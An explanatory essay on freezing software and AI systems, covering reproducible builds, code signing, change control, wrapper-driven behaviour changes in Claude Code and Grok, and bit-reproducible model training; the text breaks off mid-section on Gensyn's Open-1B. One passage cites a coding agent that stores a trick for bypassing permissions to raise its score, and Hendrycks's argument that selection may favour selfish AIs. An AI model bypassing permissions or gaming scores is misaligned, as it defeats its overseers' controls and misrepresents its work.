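# Reproducible builds, immutable infrastructure and change control as precedents for freezing AI systems

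## What it means to freeze software or an AI system

Freezing software means preventing changes to it unless someone with the authority to change it agrees. Software is easy to change. Anyone who can write to a disk can alter the programs on it, a vendor can update millions of machines overnight, and an administrator who repairs one server by hand may leave it slightly different from the others for years. Engineers have developed several practices to prevent unapproved changes: reproducible builds, code signing, verified boot, immutable infrastructure and, in aviation, certification change control. It is harder to say whether these practices could freeze an AI system, because its behavior comes from a large file of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, together with everything its operator places around that file.

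### From source code to program, from data to weights

A program starts as source code, human-readable text in a programming language such as C. A tool called a compiler translates the text into the numeric instructions that a processor executes, and other tools pack the result into a file that users can install. Engineers call this process the build and the finished file an artifact. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a page from the project that promotes repeatable builds, counts executables, distribution packages and filesystem images as artifacts but excludes by-products such as build logs. The project also lists factors other than the source that affect the artifact, such as the versions of other software that the program depends on, the settings of the build tools and even the machine's language and region settings. Two people who build the same source on different machines can therefore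 get different files.

A learned model is made differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the steps. Developers collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. Training code passes the data through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. When the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting weights, together with the model's code, turn an input into an output. Developers then often fine-tune the model, training it further on additional data, such as radiological images, to adapt its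 weights to a particular use.

The weights are saved in a file that people can copy, send and store like any other artifact. There may be many such files. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, counts as weights both the intermediate checkpoints that developers save during training and the fine-tuned versions made later. Anyone who proposes to freeze "the model" therefore has to specify which file they mean.

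A model resembles a compiled program but has no exact equivalent of source code. A programmer who wants to know why a program adds 20% to a price can look for the line that does so. A model's closest equivalents to source code are its training data and training code, and neither contains a line that determines how the model will answer a given question. Even developers often find it difficult to predict how a model will acquire a new capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

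Users normally deal with more than a model's weights. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The wrapper is everything around the weights that shapes behavior. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before each conversation), memory, tools, retrieved documents, the sampling settings that control how random each word choice is, and the software that serves the model to users. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, without using any computing power.

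### Hashes and signatures

Most methods of freezing depend on a quick way to tell whether two files are the same. Comparing them bit by bit is impractical when one is on someone else's computer or runs to hundreds of gigabytes, so engineers compare hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification, sets out seven such procedures, whose outputs are 160 to 512 bits long however large the input. One of them, SHA-256, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. "Hello" differs from "hello" by a single bit in the usual encoding, but its hash begins 185f8db3.

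Any change to a file will almost certainly change its hash. With a secure hash function, it is also computationally infeasible to construct a file that matches a given hash, or to find two files with the same hash. An attacker therefore cannot feasibly make a malicious program whose hash matches that of the genuine one. However, the size of the difference between two hashes does not indicate how large or important the change to the file was, so correcting a spelling mistake can alter the hash as much as adding a hidden back door.

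A hash does not show who approved a file, since an attacker who replaces the file on a website can also replace the hash published next to it. A digital signature, which is a value made with a secret key, does let anyone check who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. NIST's original *Secure Hash Standard* (1993) describes how the sender uses the hash to generate the signature and the receiver recomputes the hash to verify it.

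In a small example of RSA, a common signature scheme, a publisher might keep the number 7 secret and announce the numbers 3 and 33. Suppose the file's hash is 4. The publisher computes 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16³, which is 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the file's hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the calculation still gives 4, and the check fails. To forge a signature, an attacker would need the secret 7, and working that out from the public numbers requires splitting 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11. Factoring 33 is easy, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows how to factor those in a reasonable time on ordinary computers.

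Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures work on a file of weights exactly as they do on a program. SHA-256 accepts inputs of up to 2⁶⁴ bits, or more than two million terabytes, far larger than any model. A signature on the file shows that the holder of a key approved those bits, but it gives no assurance about what the model will do.

### Three meanings of freezing

People who speak of freezing a system may have any of three aims in mind.

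- **Identical copies:** every running copy is the same as the approved original, bit for bit. A hash is enough to check this.
- **Approved succession:** no new version replaces the old one without a decision by whoever has the right to make it. This depends on signatures and also on rules inside an organization.
- **Constant behavior:** the system goes on responding as it did before. This is usually what users and regulators care about, and no fingerprint of a file can establish it for a whole AI system.

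Any one of these can hold while another fails. A company could run ten thousand identical copies of a program and replace them all overnight with identical copies of a version no one had reviewed. An approved upgrade may change behavior a great deal, and is often meant to. Rebuilding a program an hour later may give it a new timestamp, and therefore a new hash, without changing how it works.

With AI systems, the most common confusion is between identical copies and constant behavior. Identical copies of a model can behave differently if the software around them changes. This happened in the spring of 2026 with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, which consists of a Claude model inside a wrapper. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on April 16 its engineers added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words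 and final replies at 100 words unless the task required more. They wanted to make a new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Later, while investigating user complaints, the engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They withdrew the line on April 20.

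A three percent effect on one evaluation is modest, and Anthropic blames the line only in combination with other prompt changes. But the comparison is clean because the engineers kept the model constant and varied the prompt. Opus 4.6 had been in Claude Code since February. By Anthropic's account, its weights should have had the same hash on April 15 and April 17, even though the assistant built on them had become somewhat worse at writing code.

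Two other changes to the wrapper had already caused problems that spring. On March 4 the company reduced how long the models reason by default before answering, and it reversed the decision on April 7 after users complained. On March 26 it shipped a change that should have discarded the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break. Instead, a bug discarded it again at every later turn, so the assistant continued its task without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users who reached the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface noticed nothing, because the interface had not changed. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) also concluded that the fault lay in the software around the models. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague general decline,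 which Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce.

Changes to a wrapper can have far worse results than clumsy code. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on July 7 had restored a set of discarded instructions, including one that told the model to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers removed and tested individual lines and narrowed the cause to three of them. The company blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

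A company has an obvious interest in that diagnosis, and Musk complicated it. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. The two accounts are compatible, because the instructions may well have triggered the replies while the model may have learned the content behind them in training. If so, a developer who wants constant behavior has to control the weights and wrapper together, and also decide over what range of inputs, and within what tolerance, two responses count as the same.

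### Why some want AI frozen

Besides the familiar aim of reliability, evolutionary theory offers a reason to freeze AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three and fears that selection will then favor selfish ones. If every copy were exact and every successor needed approval, selection would have no heritable variation to work on. Hendrycks himself looks instead to the design of AI objectives, constraints on AI systems, and institutions. A freeze would also have to cover the wrapper as well as the weights, because inherited changes can occur there too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that stores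 a trick for bypassing permissions as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again.

### Five practices and their questions

The practices that engineers already use each answer a narrower question than "is it frozen?"

| Practice | Question | How engineers answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | Did this file come from that source? | Independent parties repeat the build and compare hashes |
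| Code signing | Who approved it? | The publisher signs the file, and the recipient's machine checks the signature |
| Verified boot | Will the machine refuse anything else? | Each stage of start-up checks the signature of the next before running it |
| Immutable infrastructure | Do the running copies still match? | Operators never alter a server in use; they replace it |
| Change control | Who may change it? | No one alters an approved item without a recorded request, an analysis of the effects and an authorization |

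The first question has no easy answer for most software. The source code of free software is open to everyone, but most people install programs that someone else has already compiled. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the free operating system Debian, says that nobody really knows how these programs correspond to the source code, including the people who compile them. He adds that building insecure software reproducibly does not make it secure.

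Code signing and verified boot both rely on signatures, but they differ in what happens when the check fails. With signing alone, a user may see a warning and click past it. Verified boot removes that choice at start-up, which also limits the owner's freedom to run other software.

Immutable infrastructure is a response to what the software developer Martin Fowler calls configuration drift, meaning unrecorded ad hoc changes to a system. *Phoenix Server* (Fowler, 2012) points out that tools which reapply a standard configuration can spot drift only in the areas they have been told to control. Rebuilding the server from scratch also removes drift everywhere else. An AI wrapper has many uncontrolled areas, such as its memory and retrieved documents.

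Unlike the other four practices, change control primarily governs people. It is also the only one that requires anyone to ask what a change will do before it goes in. In May 2025, two months before the antisemitic posts, Grok began raising "white genocide" with users, and xAI traced this to an unauthorized edit of its prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company already had a review process for such edits and that whoever made this one bypassed it. xAI promised further checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review.

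## Reproducible builds: getting the same bits from the same source

Someone other than the publisher can check whether a program came from its published source code by building that code again. If the new file has the same hash as the published one, nobody altered the program between source and download, unless the tampering affected both builds. Volunteers have spent more than twelve years applying this method to a whole operating system, and they have not quite finished.

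*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) traces the practice to the 1990s, when the company Cygnus made the GNU compiler and related tools reproducible because it considered mismatched outputs from the same source a sign of poor engineering. Bitcoin's developers did the same for their program in 2011, so that nobody could slip wallet-stealing code into the version users downloaded. Tor Browser's developers followed in 2013 because they feared attacks aimed at their users, and that year Debian's developers began discussing how to do it for tens of thousands of packages.

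### What the definition requires

The Reproducible Builds project defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". The claim therefore covers only the specified artifacts, and only when all three inputs are the same.

The source code is usually either a particular revision from a version-control system, which records every change to the code, or an archive file that the developers release. The two should have the same contents, but the people behind the XZ Utils backdoor exploited a difference between them.

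The build environment is the set of tools and settings used to run a build. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* explains that the definition of a reproducible build includes the environment because compiler output changes between versions as optimizations improve, so nobody could promise the same bytes under all circumstances. A description of the environment may include tool versions, language settings, the operating system, the processor type, the build directory, the user's name and the time zone. Whoever claims that a build is reproducible decides which of these matter, and the project advises keeping the list short. A build that produces identical output only under a particular username and in a particular directory technically qualifies, but few people will manage to repeat it.

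Reproducibility differs from determinism in requiring that "any party" can get the same bits. A publisher who builds twice on one machine and gets the same bits has shown only that the build is deterministic.

The contributors who drafted the definition in 2016 required results to be "bit-by-bit identical" and ruled out any specialized program for comparing them. If a build leaves harmless clutter in the file, the build itself has to remove it, and the file must still work afterwards. The comparison then needs only a hash, so nobody has to trust a more complicated tool to decide which differences count.

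The wording of the definition is still in dispute. *Collaborative Working Sessions*, the notes from the project's 2025 summit, records a complaint that the definition does not suit everyone and a wish for it to include the reason for reproducible builds. Josefsson (2025), in *"Reproducible build" definition in OpenSSF glossary*, objects that the clause about the same environment may mislead people. A package can be reproducible without anyone having tried to reproduce it. In Josefsson's view, end users benefit only from verified reproducible builds, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Reproducible Build* defines as results that someone independent has reproduced.

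### Why the same source gives different bits

Ordinary build tools record many details of the moment and machine on which they run.

| Source of variation | How it gets into the file | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Tools and archive formats write the current date into their output | Tools read a fixed date from a setting named SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| Build paths | The compiler records the directory in which it ran | Compiler options that record relative paths, or a rebuild in the same directory |
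| File order | The filesystem lists files in no fixed order, and the tools follow it | Sort the list first |
| Locale | Sorting rules and date formats depend on the machine's language settings | Set one locale for every build |
| Parallelism | Jobs that run side by side finish in a different order each time | Combine their results in a fixed order |
| Random identifiers | Tools generate random labels, or go through a table in random order | Compute the label from the file's contents, and sort the table |

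Timestamps cause the most trouble, according to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*. SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is an environment variable, a named value that every program in a build can read, and it gives build tools a fixed date to use instead of the current time. The date is stored as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If the value is 1777593600, a tool that supports the variable writes May 1, 2026 into its output, regardless of when the build runs. Debian automatically sets the variable to the date of the latest entry in a package's changelog, according to Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, so a rebuild ten years later carries the same date.

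Resetting the computer's clock before each build would not be enough, because builds take varying amounts of time and a tool that runs near the end would still record a different second. Some developers object that SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, the environment variable that gives build tools a fixed timestamp, makes their programs report a false time. The Reproducible Builds project replies that users can already set their clocks to any time. The developers of Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, rejected support for the variable, so Debian maintains its own modified version. As a last resort, a packager can use a library that intercepts every request for the time and returns a fixed answer, but in Tor Browser's builds that library interacted badly with parallel compilation and itself caused variation.

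Other variations are harder to predict. According to the October 2025 report from Reproducible Builds (2025), a contributor found that the build tools ninja and samurai order some of their work by comparing memory addresses, which can change from run to run.

Estimates of how common each cause is depend on whether one counts kinds of problem or affected packages. Drexel and colleagues tallied the 422 kinds of problem that Debian's contributors had documented by November 2023, and classed 30% as timestamps, 17% as randomness and 16% as paths. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, automatically searched the differences in about 86,000 mismatched packages and found build dates in 14.8% of them and random build identifiers in 2.2%. Their four search rules together explained only about a fifth of the mismatches, so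 people still have to find most causes.

### One package through an independent rebuild

Duperemove, a small utility that finds duplicate data on a disk, can illustrate how Debian packages are independently rebuilt with the tools Levsen lists.

1. Debian's own build machine compiles duperemove. Along with the package, it writes a .buildinfo file that records the version of every package installed on the machine at the time.
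2. Debian publishes the package on its download servers.
3. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, finds the package there and passes the .buildinfo file to a program named debrebuild.
4. Debrebuild fetches the listed versions from an archive of old Debian packages, assembles them into a minimal Debian system and compiles duperemove again inside it, isolated from the rest of the machine.
5. The service compares its package with the one that Debian distributes. If the two differ, a program named diffoscope unpacks both and shows where.

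In August 2025 a Debian developer asked for help because duperemove did not build identically each time. According to that month's report from Reproducible Builds (2025), the apparent cause was that the linker, the tool that joins a program's compiled pieces into one file, joined them in an order that depended on how the filesystem listed them. The suggested fix was to sort the list by a rule that does not depend on the machine's language settings.

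Felix Moessbauer of Siemens found source packages in Debian's archive that shared a name and version but had different hashes, so the .buildinfo record does not always show exactly which packages the original build used.

Relying on one rebuilder only moves the user's trust from Debian to whoever runs the rebuilder. "Do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Levsen asked his audience in May 2026, when Debian had five or six instances of the rebuilding software and Fedora, another Linux distribution, had one. A tool called repro-threshold, which Reproducible Builds (2026) describes in its June report, checks several rebuilders' results on the user's machine. It intercepts each package download and blocks installation unless enough independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced the package. Installation also fails if any dependency lacks this confirmation. The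 tool is still a demonstration, and most Debian users install packages without this check.

### Debian's record

Reproducible Builds tests Debian in two ways. Its older system builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions to see what makes the output vary. The newer one, reproduce.debian.net, tries to repeat the build that produced the file users download. The rates below come from Levsen's talk, except the older system's rate for forky, which comes from Reproducible Builds' undated results page. The trixie and forky figures are for 64-bit PCs.

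| Debian release | Two builds under varied conditions | Rebuild of the shipped file, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| stretch (2017) | 93.2% | not covered |
| buster (2019) | 93.9% | not covered |
| bullseye (2021) | 96.2% | not covered |
| bookworm (2023) | 96.9% | not covered |
| trixie (2025) | no final figure | 95.6% |
| forky (in preparation) | 95.4% | 97.2% |

The two tests can disagree about the same package. A program that records its build directory fails the older test when the tester changes the directory, but it passes when the rebuilder uses the original one. The older test also counts the 0.9% of forky's packages that did not compile, a failure that is less likely when the rebuilder reinstalls the software versions the package once compiled with. A package can also pass the older test even though the file on Debian's servers came from a faulty or compromised build, because that test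 doesn't check the file.

Paul Gevers of Debian's release team acknowledges that some people call the newer test the easy one. In *Re* (2026), a follow-up to one of his own announcements, he answers that it tests what matters to users, whether others can reproduce the programs users actually run.

Some reproducibility rates are below the average. In May 2026, forky's rate was about 91% on two less common processor types. The rate for trixie's security updates, where a tampered file could do the most harm, was only 82.7% on 64-bit PCs, although just 15 source packages caused that shortfall.

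Getting this far has taken a lot of repair work. By Levsen's count, contributors had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs by May 2026, roughly one a day for twelve years, and 262 patches were waiting. He also gives a total of 47,362 bugs over the same period, which seems to include the many packages that constant rebuilding showed no longer compiled.

For most of that time reproducibility was only a recommendation. Debian's rules had said since 2017 that packages should build reproducibly, but Debian took no action against those that did not. On May 9, 2026, the release team changed the software that moves packages into "testing", the collection from which Debian makes its next release. The software now blocks new packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce, and existing packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*).

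The exceptions are considerable. Packages that were already unreproducible may stay, because the team does not yet consider the problem serious enough to remove them. A maintainer who cannot fix a package can file a request explaining why. The team also keeps a list of exempt packages, such as the special ones the installer uses, and can ignore results from particular processor types. Levsen considers reaching 100% "a political decision and nothing technical", since Debian could stop shipping the packages that fail. Drexel and colleagues expect such a decision to be controversial, because some developers refuse to make their programs reproducible and other programs have no maintainer.

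### Does it work elsewhere, and does it last?

Debian has strict rules and a dedicated team, so other projects might not match its success. In November 2023, Arch Linux, which makes fewer changes than Debian to the software it packages, had reproduced 75.8% of its packages, while Drexel and colleagues put Debian at 95.2%.

Malka and colleagues tested a larger set of software, the Nix package collection. Nix is a package manager whose recipes declare every input to a build, and it runs each build in a sandbox that hides everything else on the machine. The researchers took 17 snapshots of the collection from 2017 to 2023, rebuilt 709,816 packages in 14,296 hours of machine time, and compared the results with the files that Nix's servers had produced years before. More than 99% of the packages still compiled. The share that matched bit for bit ranged from 69% to 91% and rose over the period,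 apart from a sharp drop in June 2020. According to a Reproducible Builds summary, a newer report from Malka's group puts the peak at 93% in 2024.

The drop in 2020 shows how much reproducibility depends on a few shared tools. An update to pip, the program that installs Python packages, changed how it compiled them, and the reproducible share of Nix's Python packages fell to 6%. It was back at 98% by April 2023. Repairs are often accidental too. In a sample of 100 changes that made a package reproducible, 93 didn't mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine updates to newer versions. The smaller set of core packages that Nix's community monitors for reproducibility stayed above 95% from May 2019 on, which suggests that reproducibility lasts only if someone keeps monitoring it.

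A build that is reproducible today may not be reproducible in five years. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) studied 18,904 app versions, some dating from 2018, that had once been confirmed as reproducible by F-Droid, an app store that compiles free Android apps from source. They recreated the Debian system of the time for each version and tried to recompile it. 83.7% compiled, and 94% of those matched the original bit for bit, so roughly 79% of the whole set remained reproducible.

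Missing components accounted for about 76% of the failures to compile, and missing source code for another 10%. Companies and volunteers had taken down files that the builds needed to download. Compilers caused far fewer of these failures. Nix did better because its servers keep old inputs, including source code, and the researchers used them. A reproducible build therefore depends on an archive that someone keeps paying for. Debian's archive goes back to 2005, while Arch keeps packages in its own archive for only a few years before passing them to the Internet Archive. Drexel and colleagues judge that smaller projects cannot afford such archives.

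Computing power is a smaller obstacle than labor. The same researchers ran their Arch rebuilder on a refurbished PC with 16 gigabytes of memory, although the largest packages needed twice that. The labor is harder to supply because someone must trace each difference to its cause. Malka and colleagues cite an interview study of 24 experts in reproducible builds, who saw the goal as impractical because of the workload, a lack of support within their organizations and poor communication with the projects whose code they needed to change. The interviewers concluded that "much of the industry believes [R-B] is out of reach". Interviews measure perceptions, and the Nix results suggest that this perception is too gloomy for free software with good infrastructure. Those results provide little evidence about companies that build proprietary programs, whose source outsiders cannot see.

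### What a match proves

If independent parties rebuild a package and all get the published hash, the published file is what that source, environment and set of instructions produce. Someone who breaks into the publisher's build machine and adds malicious code there, as attackers did at the software company SolarWinds, can't hide it, because every uncompromised rebuild will produce a different hash. To succeed, the attacker would have to compromise all the rebuilders in the same way.

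A match between builds does not show that the source is harmless or that its authors approved the release. Any security flaw in the source will appear in every copy.

A mismatch between builds is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem. *Reproducible Builds*, a chapter in the manual of a GNU project that rebuilds compilers from scratch, notes that the cause is usually a timestamp or a path but takes time to find. Some mismatches do expose real faults. In 2025 a developer of Tails, a Linux system designed for anonymity, was investigating why one of its files no longer came out the same in every build. The file was a cache generated by AppArmor, a part of Linux that restricts what each program may do. AppArmor's developer John Johansen confirmed the problem in version 4.1.0 and found that it was a security bug. AppArmor sometimes enforced permissions that differed from those its policy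 specified. The Reproducible Builds project reported in August 2025 that a fix was still in progress.

Drexel and colleagues found another fault with their Arch rebuilder. It affected 16 packages related to Certbot, which obtains the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. Arch's packaging script updated the version number after the build system had used the old number to choose a library, so the shipped packages came from a different version of the library than the script specified. Neither the AppArmor fault nor the Certbot fault was an attack, and nobody was looking for a security problem in either case.

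### A compiler that cannot be trusted

Rebuilders all need a compiler, and they usually use the same one. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker changes a compiler's source so that the compiler adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, and adds both of these malicious behaviors whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker then compiles this source once, keeps the resulting program, and restores the original, clean source. After that, compiling the clean source with the corrupt compiler produces another corrupt compiler, and anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong.

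Rebuilding does not reveal a compromise in tools or inputs that all the rebuilders share, because they all get the same corrupt bits and report a match. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki make a similar argument in their 2026 paper *Attestable Build Chain*, whose abstract Reproducible Builds reprints. They argue that a rebuild cannot show that the original build used the intended tools and inputs, so it may repeat a compromised build. They propose recording which files a build opens while it runs, as evidence that others can check without rebuilding.

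David A. Wheeler's test for Thompson's attack, diverse double-compiling, uses the suspect compiler A, its source code s, and a second compiler T from elsewhere. Let c(P, s) be the file that compiler P produces from source s. The tester first compiles s with T, giving X₁ = c(T, s). X₁ will not have the same bits as A, because T translates code in its own way. But if neither compiler has been tampered with, X₁ and A must do the same thing, because they are translations of the same source. The tester then compiles s with X₁, giving X₂ = c(X₁, s).

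If A was built by compiling its own source with itself, so that A = c(A, s), then X₂ should be identical to A, since two programs that do the same thing produce the same output from the same input. If A contains Thompson's trick and T does not, X₁ and X₂ will be clean and X₂ will differ from A. T can be a poor compiler with other flaws, as long as it does not contain the same trick. The build must be deterministic, because otherwise X₂ could differ from a clean A by chance.

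Bootstrappable builds aim to reduce the need for a trusted compiler. They start from a very small program that a person can inspect, then build larger and larger compilers from source until they reach a modern one. GNU Mes is one such effort, though one of its developers, Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, notes that it still relies on very old versions of the GNU compiler and of a basic system library.

### XZ Utils

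In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer looking into a minor slowdown, discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression library included in most Linux systems. A maintainer who used the name Jia Tan had spent about three years gaining the project's trust before inserting it. The back door would have let the attacker run commands on other people's machines through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

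An ordinary rebuild would not have caught the back door. The malicious code sat in compressed files that looked like test data, and a script extracted it during the build. The script was in the release archive that Linux distributions downloaded but not in the project's public repository. Debian's rebuilders, like anyone else starting from that archive, would have reproduced the back door bit for bit and reported a match.

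Building the library once from the repository and once from the release archive might have exposed the attack, because the two files would have differed. Julien Malka, who led the Nix study, published an article in 2025 on how bitwise reproducibility could have helped to detect the attack in Nix's Linux distribution. The comparison is useful only if the build is otherwise reproducible, since random differences would hide the one that matters. Somebody would also have had to investigate the mismatch, and release archives often differ from repositories for innocent reasons. Jia Tan could have made the builds match by putting the script in the repository as well, but other developers would then have had a better chance of noticing it.

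### When nobody can repeat the build

Debian and Nix build their packages themselves, so they know how each one was built. Much other software reaches users through registries, where authors upload finished files from their own machines. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, argue that verifying such a package takes more than a repeatable build, because the verifier must also work out from public information which source revision, tools and commands the author used.

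They tried this automatically for 34,005 packages from four registries. Most packages carry no signed record of how the author built them.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | about 65% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | about 27% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | about 32% |
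| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | about 56% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The true rates are lower, because the researchers left out packages with no link to a public repository. They failed most often because they could not identify the right revision of the source. Random variation was not the main obstacle, since when they built each package twice themselves, the two copies were identical in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the registry. Among the mismatches they analyzed, 61% of the causes were differing tool versions, files generated by the author's automated release process, or changes that this process made to the source.

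They also define "matched" more loosely than Reproducible Builds does, accepting files that differ only in packaging details such as timestamps, or in content that never runs, such as documentation. The looser standard makes a large difference for Python, the language in which most AI software reaches its users. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026) rebuilt popular Python packages with two automated tools, and only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilt files were identical to the published ones. They then used a third tool that applies rules about harmless differences and records a proof for each decision. Where the source was the same, it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% as equivalent.

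Malka and colleagues doubt that the looser standard is necessary, given how far Nix has come with the strict one. Their argument is strong where a single organization controls the build, but it is of little use to someone checking a file that a stranger uploaded to PyPI. The looser standard also requires users to trust the rules that excuse the differences. The developers of the messaging app Signal faced this problem in 2025, when Google's Play Store began altering small parts of the app after they uploaded it. Greyson Parrelli, one of the developers, was reluctant to make their comparison script ignore the changes, because that would complicate a script that anyone could read.

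Solarin and colleagues also define an even looser standard that lets two files differ in their code as long as they behave the same. They did not test it, because the available methods for showing that two arbitrary packages behave the same can be incomplete or wrong.

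## Reproducible training: rebuilding a model from its data

Debian's rebuilders check a package by compiling its source again. The equivalent for a model would be to train it again on the same data with the same code and compare the hashes of the two weight files. With ordinary tools the hashes will not match, even if nobody has done anything wrong. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a small language model whose training other people can repeat bit for bit, one step at a time. The training ran several times slower than usual.

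### Why a repeated run gives different weights

Computers do most of the arithmetic of training in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps about seven decimal digits, and near 100 million it can store only multiples of 8. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can therefore give a different total:

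- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second sum, the bracket should come to −99,999,999. That is not a multiple of 8, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

Training consists largely of long sums. An ordinary processor adds the numbers from one end to the other, while a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, may split a sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial totals in a pattern that varies with the hardware. The totals usually differ only in the last digits, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so two runs that began identically diverge.

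*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some machines multiply and add in one fused operation that rounds once, while others round after each step. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 with one rounding and 0 with two. Compilers choose between the two methods differently on different hardware.

Single-precision numbers closer to zero than about 10⁻³⁸ are slow to compute with. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

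Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. Programmers normally make these repeatable by supplying a seed, a number from which the generator computes the sequence. But an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own generator, so the same seed gives a different sequence on each.

The order of the data can change too. Each step uses a batch of examples, and standard software assigns them to GPUs in an order that depends on the number of GPUs. If a cluster loses a machine and restarts with fewer GPUs, it will go through the remaining data in a different order.

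Finally, each GPU calculates gradients, which indicate how its share of the batch would change each weight, and the cluster adds them up. NVIDIA's communication software sets the order of addition based on the number of GPUs and the connections between them. If a single device adds the same gradients, its total matches the cluster's to about one part in 10¹¹, but the bits differ, and so does the hash.

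Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which makes a run repeatable on one machine but not on a different type of GPU. Even repeatability on one machine can be useful. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) trained a small model to classify heart rhythms 20 times, changing only the random starting weights. Shkolnikov scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The average over all the rhythms varied by only 4.1 percentage points, but the score for one rare arrhythmia ranged from 0.766 to 0.969. The test set had just 14 cases of that arrhythmia, so a few changed predictions could move the score a long way, but two models trained with the same code could still fail different patients.

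Shkolnikov then calculated the starting weights from a formula, fixed the order of the batches and replaced the GPU operations whose results varied. Separate runs on the same hardware now gave files with the same hash. The model had only 1.83 million weights, and the result does not extend to other hardware.

### How Gensyn made Open-1B repeatable

Gensyn has a commercial reason to want every machine to produce identical bits. It is building a market for computing power where anyone can offer hardware, from a data center to a MacBook, and Gensyn's *Verde* explains that the company needs a way to check the work of suppliers it does not trust.

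Its solution begins with RepOps, a library of mathematical operations. RepOps adds every sum in one fixed order and never uses the fused operation. It replaces very small numbers with zero on all hardware, because Apple's GPUs do so anyway. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many lanes or machines share the work. In general, RepOps limits all hardware to what the least capable machine can do.

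The engineers then arranged the training text into a sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sequence depends only on the data files and the seed (42). The GPUs take windows in turn, so window *m* goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when *m* is divided by the number of GPUs. Window 1,000 goes to GPU 40 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 8 in a cluster of 16, but each training step uses the same windows in both clusters.

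The cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. Within a machine, the software adds the gradients in order of GPU number. It then adds the machines' totals in pairs, adds the first two pairs' sums together, and adds the third pair's sum last.

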